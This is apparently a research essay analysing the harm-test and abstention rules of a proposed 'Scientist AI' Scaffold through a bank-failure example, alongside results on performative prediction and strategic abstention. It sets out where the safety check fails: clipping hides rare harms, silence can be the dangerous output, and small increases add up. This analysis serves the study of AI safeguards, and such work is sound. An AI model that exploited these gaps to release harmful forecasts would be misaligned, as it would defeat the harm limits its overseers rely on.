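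Clipping can hide an increase in a rare harm even when ε is small. Suppose ε is 0.001 and a release would raise the probability of a disaster from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000. The log-odds rise by 3.9, far above a threshold of 1. But both probabilities are below ε, so clipping turns both into 0.001, the measured difference is zero, and the Scaffold releases the number. For rare catastrophes, ε therefore has to be well below the probabilities that matter.

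### Both rules applied to the bank

Let H be the failure of the original bank, and let the threshold be 1. Suppose the supervisor tosses a coin when no forecast appears, so that s = 0.5. The number with the smallest residual is 0.5. If it is released, there is no rescue and the bank fails with probability 0.8. Since logit(0.8) is 1.39 and logit(0.5) is 0, the log-odds rise by 1.39, which exceeds the threshold, so the Scaffold abstains.

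Announcing 0.501 gives almost the same residual, 0.301. But it prompts a rescue, and the bank then fails with probability 0.2. The log-odds of failure fall by 1.39, so the announcement passes the test.

The result therefore depends on how the Scaffold combines the two rules. If it picks the number with the smallest residual and then tests it, it abstains and the bank fails with probability 0.5. If it collects several numbers with nearly minimal residuals and chooses the safest, it announces 0.501 and the bank fails with probability 0.2. The paper requires only an approximately minimal residual and lets the Scaffold choose the safer of several coherent candidates. It is unclear whether a number with a residual of 0.301 counts as coherent.

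Announcing 0.501 is better for the bank, but it is an alarm rather than a forecast, because the Predictor expects a failure probability of 0.2. Heitzig's set-valued reports would take this choice away from the system. A stable mixture of 0.5 and 0.501 would not help either, since the harm test would block the announcements of 0.5.

The test does not distinguish between correct and incorrect forecasts, as the following cases show:

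| Case | Reaction to silence, s | Number considered | Residual | Change in log-odds of failure | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank, coin toss after silence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | +1.39 | noprediction |
| Original bank, no rescue after silence | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second bank, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | +0.81 | 0.6 |
| Depositors who run at 0.5 or higher | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | +2.77 | noprediction |

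If the supervisor does nothing when the system abstains, the system publishes a forecast for the original bank that is off by 0.3, because publishing it is no more dangerous than abstaining. The Scaffold would withhold a forecast of 0.8 for the depositors even though it would come true. This is sensible, since publishing that forecast would cause a bank run.

A supervisor who knows the test can learn something from an abstention. Suppose she knows that the system's candidate forecast for her bank was 0.5, which would have led to a failure probability of 0.8. The system abstains only if s is at most about 0.6, so she can infer that the Predictor estimates a considerably lower failure probability if the system abstains than if it forecasts 0.5.

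### When silence is the dangerous output

In the comparison with abstaining, Bengio and colleagues explicitly assume that withholding a prediction is the conservative option, because nothing happens by default. They say the threshold needs a separate analysis where abstaining carries risks of its own. This restriction matters for a bank, because depositors may well suspect that the bank is in trouble if a predictor that normally answers suddenly refuses to.

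Suppose they do, and the bank fails with probability 0.95 after an abstention. A forecast that leads to a failure probability of 0.8 lowers the log-odds of failure by 1.56, so it easily passes the test. A forecast that leads to a probability of 0.97 also passes, because it raises the log-odds by only 0.53. The test no longer keeps the bank safe because the probability of failure is already high at its baseline. A limit on the absolute probability of harm would flag both outputs as dangerous, but the designers would still need a third option.

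In this design, noprediction can trigger a fallback policy. For example, after an abstention, an examiner could inspect the bank, and a rescue could follow if the books are bad. By choosing that policy, the designers would partly determine s themselves. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system that acts needs a cautious default action for when the proposed action looks too risky.

Abstaining can also cause harm that H does not cover. If H is the failure of one bank, the test does not count withdrawals that an abstention causes at other banks. The designers would have to define H more broadly, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the right harmful event is very difficult.

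The paper also uses two different baselines. The harm test compares releasing one forecast with abstaining on that question, and leaves the system's behaviour on all other questions unchanged. The safety theorem compares the whole system with one that abstains on every question. People might ignore a system that always abstains but panic when a system that usually gives forecasts abstains. If the bank fails with probability 0.5 when the system always abstains and 0.95 when it abstains only on this question, a forecast that leads to a failure probability of 0.8 passes the harm test. Failure is still more likely than it would be if the system always abstained.

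Many small increases can also add up. If ten forecasts each raised the log-odds of the same harm by 0.9, each would be under a threshold of 1, but if their effects added up, they would together raise a probability of 0.01 to about 0.99. The paper therefore sets a separate limit for the whole series of releases. It assumes that a system with the ideal Predictor would stay within this limit, but leaves open how the individual thresholds would ensure this in a concrete design.

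### Why not just reward accuracy?

A simpler design would drop the consistency constraint and train a predictor to maximize its score on the forecasts it publishes. But *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* showed that such a predictor may publish a forecast that isn't self-consistent if it scores better than one that is. This can happen because the score depends both on how close the forecast is to the resulting probability and on how predictable the forecast makes the outcome.

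With squared error, the expected loss from announcing p is f(p)(1 - p)² + (1 - f(p))p². If f is smooth and the best announcement lies strictly between 0 and 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

p - f(p) = f′(p)(p - 1/2),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction at p. The best announcement is therefore a fixed point only if the reaction is flat there or the announcement is exactly one half. The milder supervisor, who rescues the bank with a probability equal to the forecast, happens to be such an exception, because her fixed point is 0.5.

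At the second bank, the expected loss is 0.3 - 0.1p, which is lowest at p = 1. A predictor that minimised it would therefore announce certain failure, as it would with the nervous depositors.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth reaction is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, the probability is zero that the best-scoring forecast is also a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1. They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes and random linear reactions. In the 948 runs that finished, the average Euclidean distance between the forecast with the best expected score and the resulting probabilities was 0.10.

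Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. If the event is binary and the slope of the reaction has a known limit, some rule keeps the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to the resulting probability. But such a rule must penalize the same error far more at some probabilities than at others, and this disparity grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every reaction within the limit.

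Repeated retraining removes the reward for making events more predictable, because it holds the resulting probability fixed while choosing each new forecast. The Scientist AI similarly separates forecasts from their effects by preventing any training signal from passing back through a released forecast to the Predictor. But neither method can create a fixed point for the original bank.

One can also reward forecasts conditional on someone's actions. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) uses zero-sum competition between predictors to make honest conditional forecasts the best strategy. The method has worked in a toy environment, and the theory assumes that all the predictors have the same information. If it extends to realistic settings, it could produce honest forecasts of what would follow a rescue, a published number or an abstention, though someone would still have to decide which number to publish.

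### Abstention by a decision maker who moves first

Abstention looks more successful in the model in *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025). A decision maker uses a classifier to accept or reject people, who can spend resources to look more qualified than they are. The decision maker first announces the classifier and the cases in which it will abstain. People then decide whether to disguise themselves. The decision maker loses up to 1 for a wrong decision and c for an abstention.

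Alkarmi and colleagues prove that, for any fixed classifier, the best abstention policy never gives a higher expected loss than having no option to abstain. This holds because one available policy is never to abstain, and under that policy people behave exactly as they would if abstention did not exist. The best policy is at least as good as that one.

In one example, people's true scores are spread evenly from -2 to 2, and those with positive scores are qualified. Each person is willing to shift their score by at most 1, and an abstention counts as a loss of 0.3. If the classifier accepts every score of zero or more, everyone between -1 and 0 moves up to 0 and gets accepted. They are a quarter of the population, so the expected loss is 0.25.

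If the classifier instead abstains on every score between -1 and 1, qualified people below 1 can move up to 1, and the classifier correctly accepts them. Unqualified people cannot reach 1, so they stay put. The classifier abstains on those between -1 and 0, and the expected loss falls to a quarter of 0.3, or 0.075. Abstention both avoids errors and makes cheating too hard for the unqualified.

The guarantee holds only for the best policy. If abstaining incurs a loss of 0.5 and the classifier abstains on every score between -2 and 2, its expected loss is 0.375, which is higher than if it never abstained.

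The decision maker avoids the fixed-point problem by moving first. It works out how people would respond to each policy and chooses the one with the lowest resulting loss. Unlike a self-consistent forecast, the policy does not have to match the outcome it causes. Choosing this way only requires that a lowest loss exists, and one always does when the number of policies is finite.

The same reasoning applies to the original bank with a fixed loss of 0.2 for each abstention. No stable mixture exists at that loss when the supervisor does nothing after an abstention, but a predictor that moves first only has to compare the losses that its own reports cause. The best number it can publish is 0.5, with an expected loss of 0.25, so it abstains and loses 0.2. If the loss for abstaining were 0.3 instead, it would publish 0.5, and that forecast would still be off by 0.3.

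The classifier also has an easier task than the bank's predictor. In the model by Alkarmi and colleagues, people can change how they look to the classifier but not whether they are qualified, so its decisions never change the fact it is trying to determine. But both forecasts and abstentions by the bank's predictor change the chance that the bank fails.
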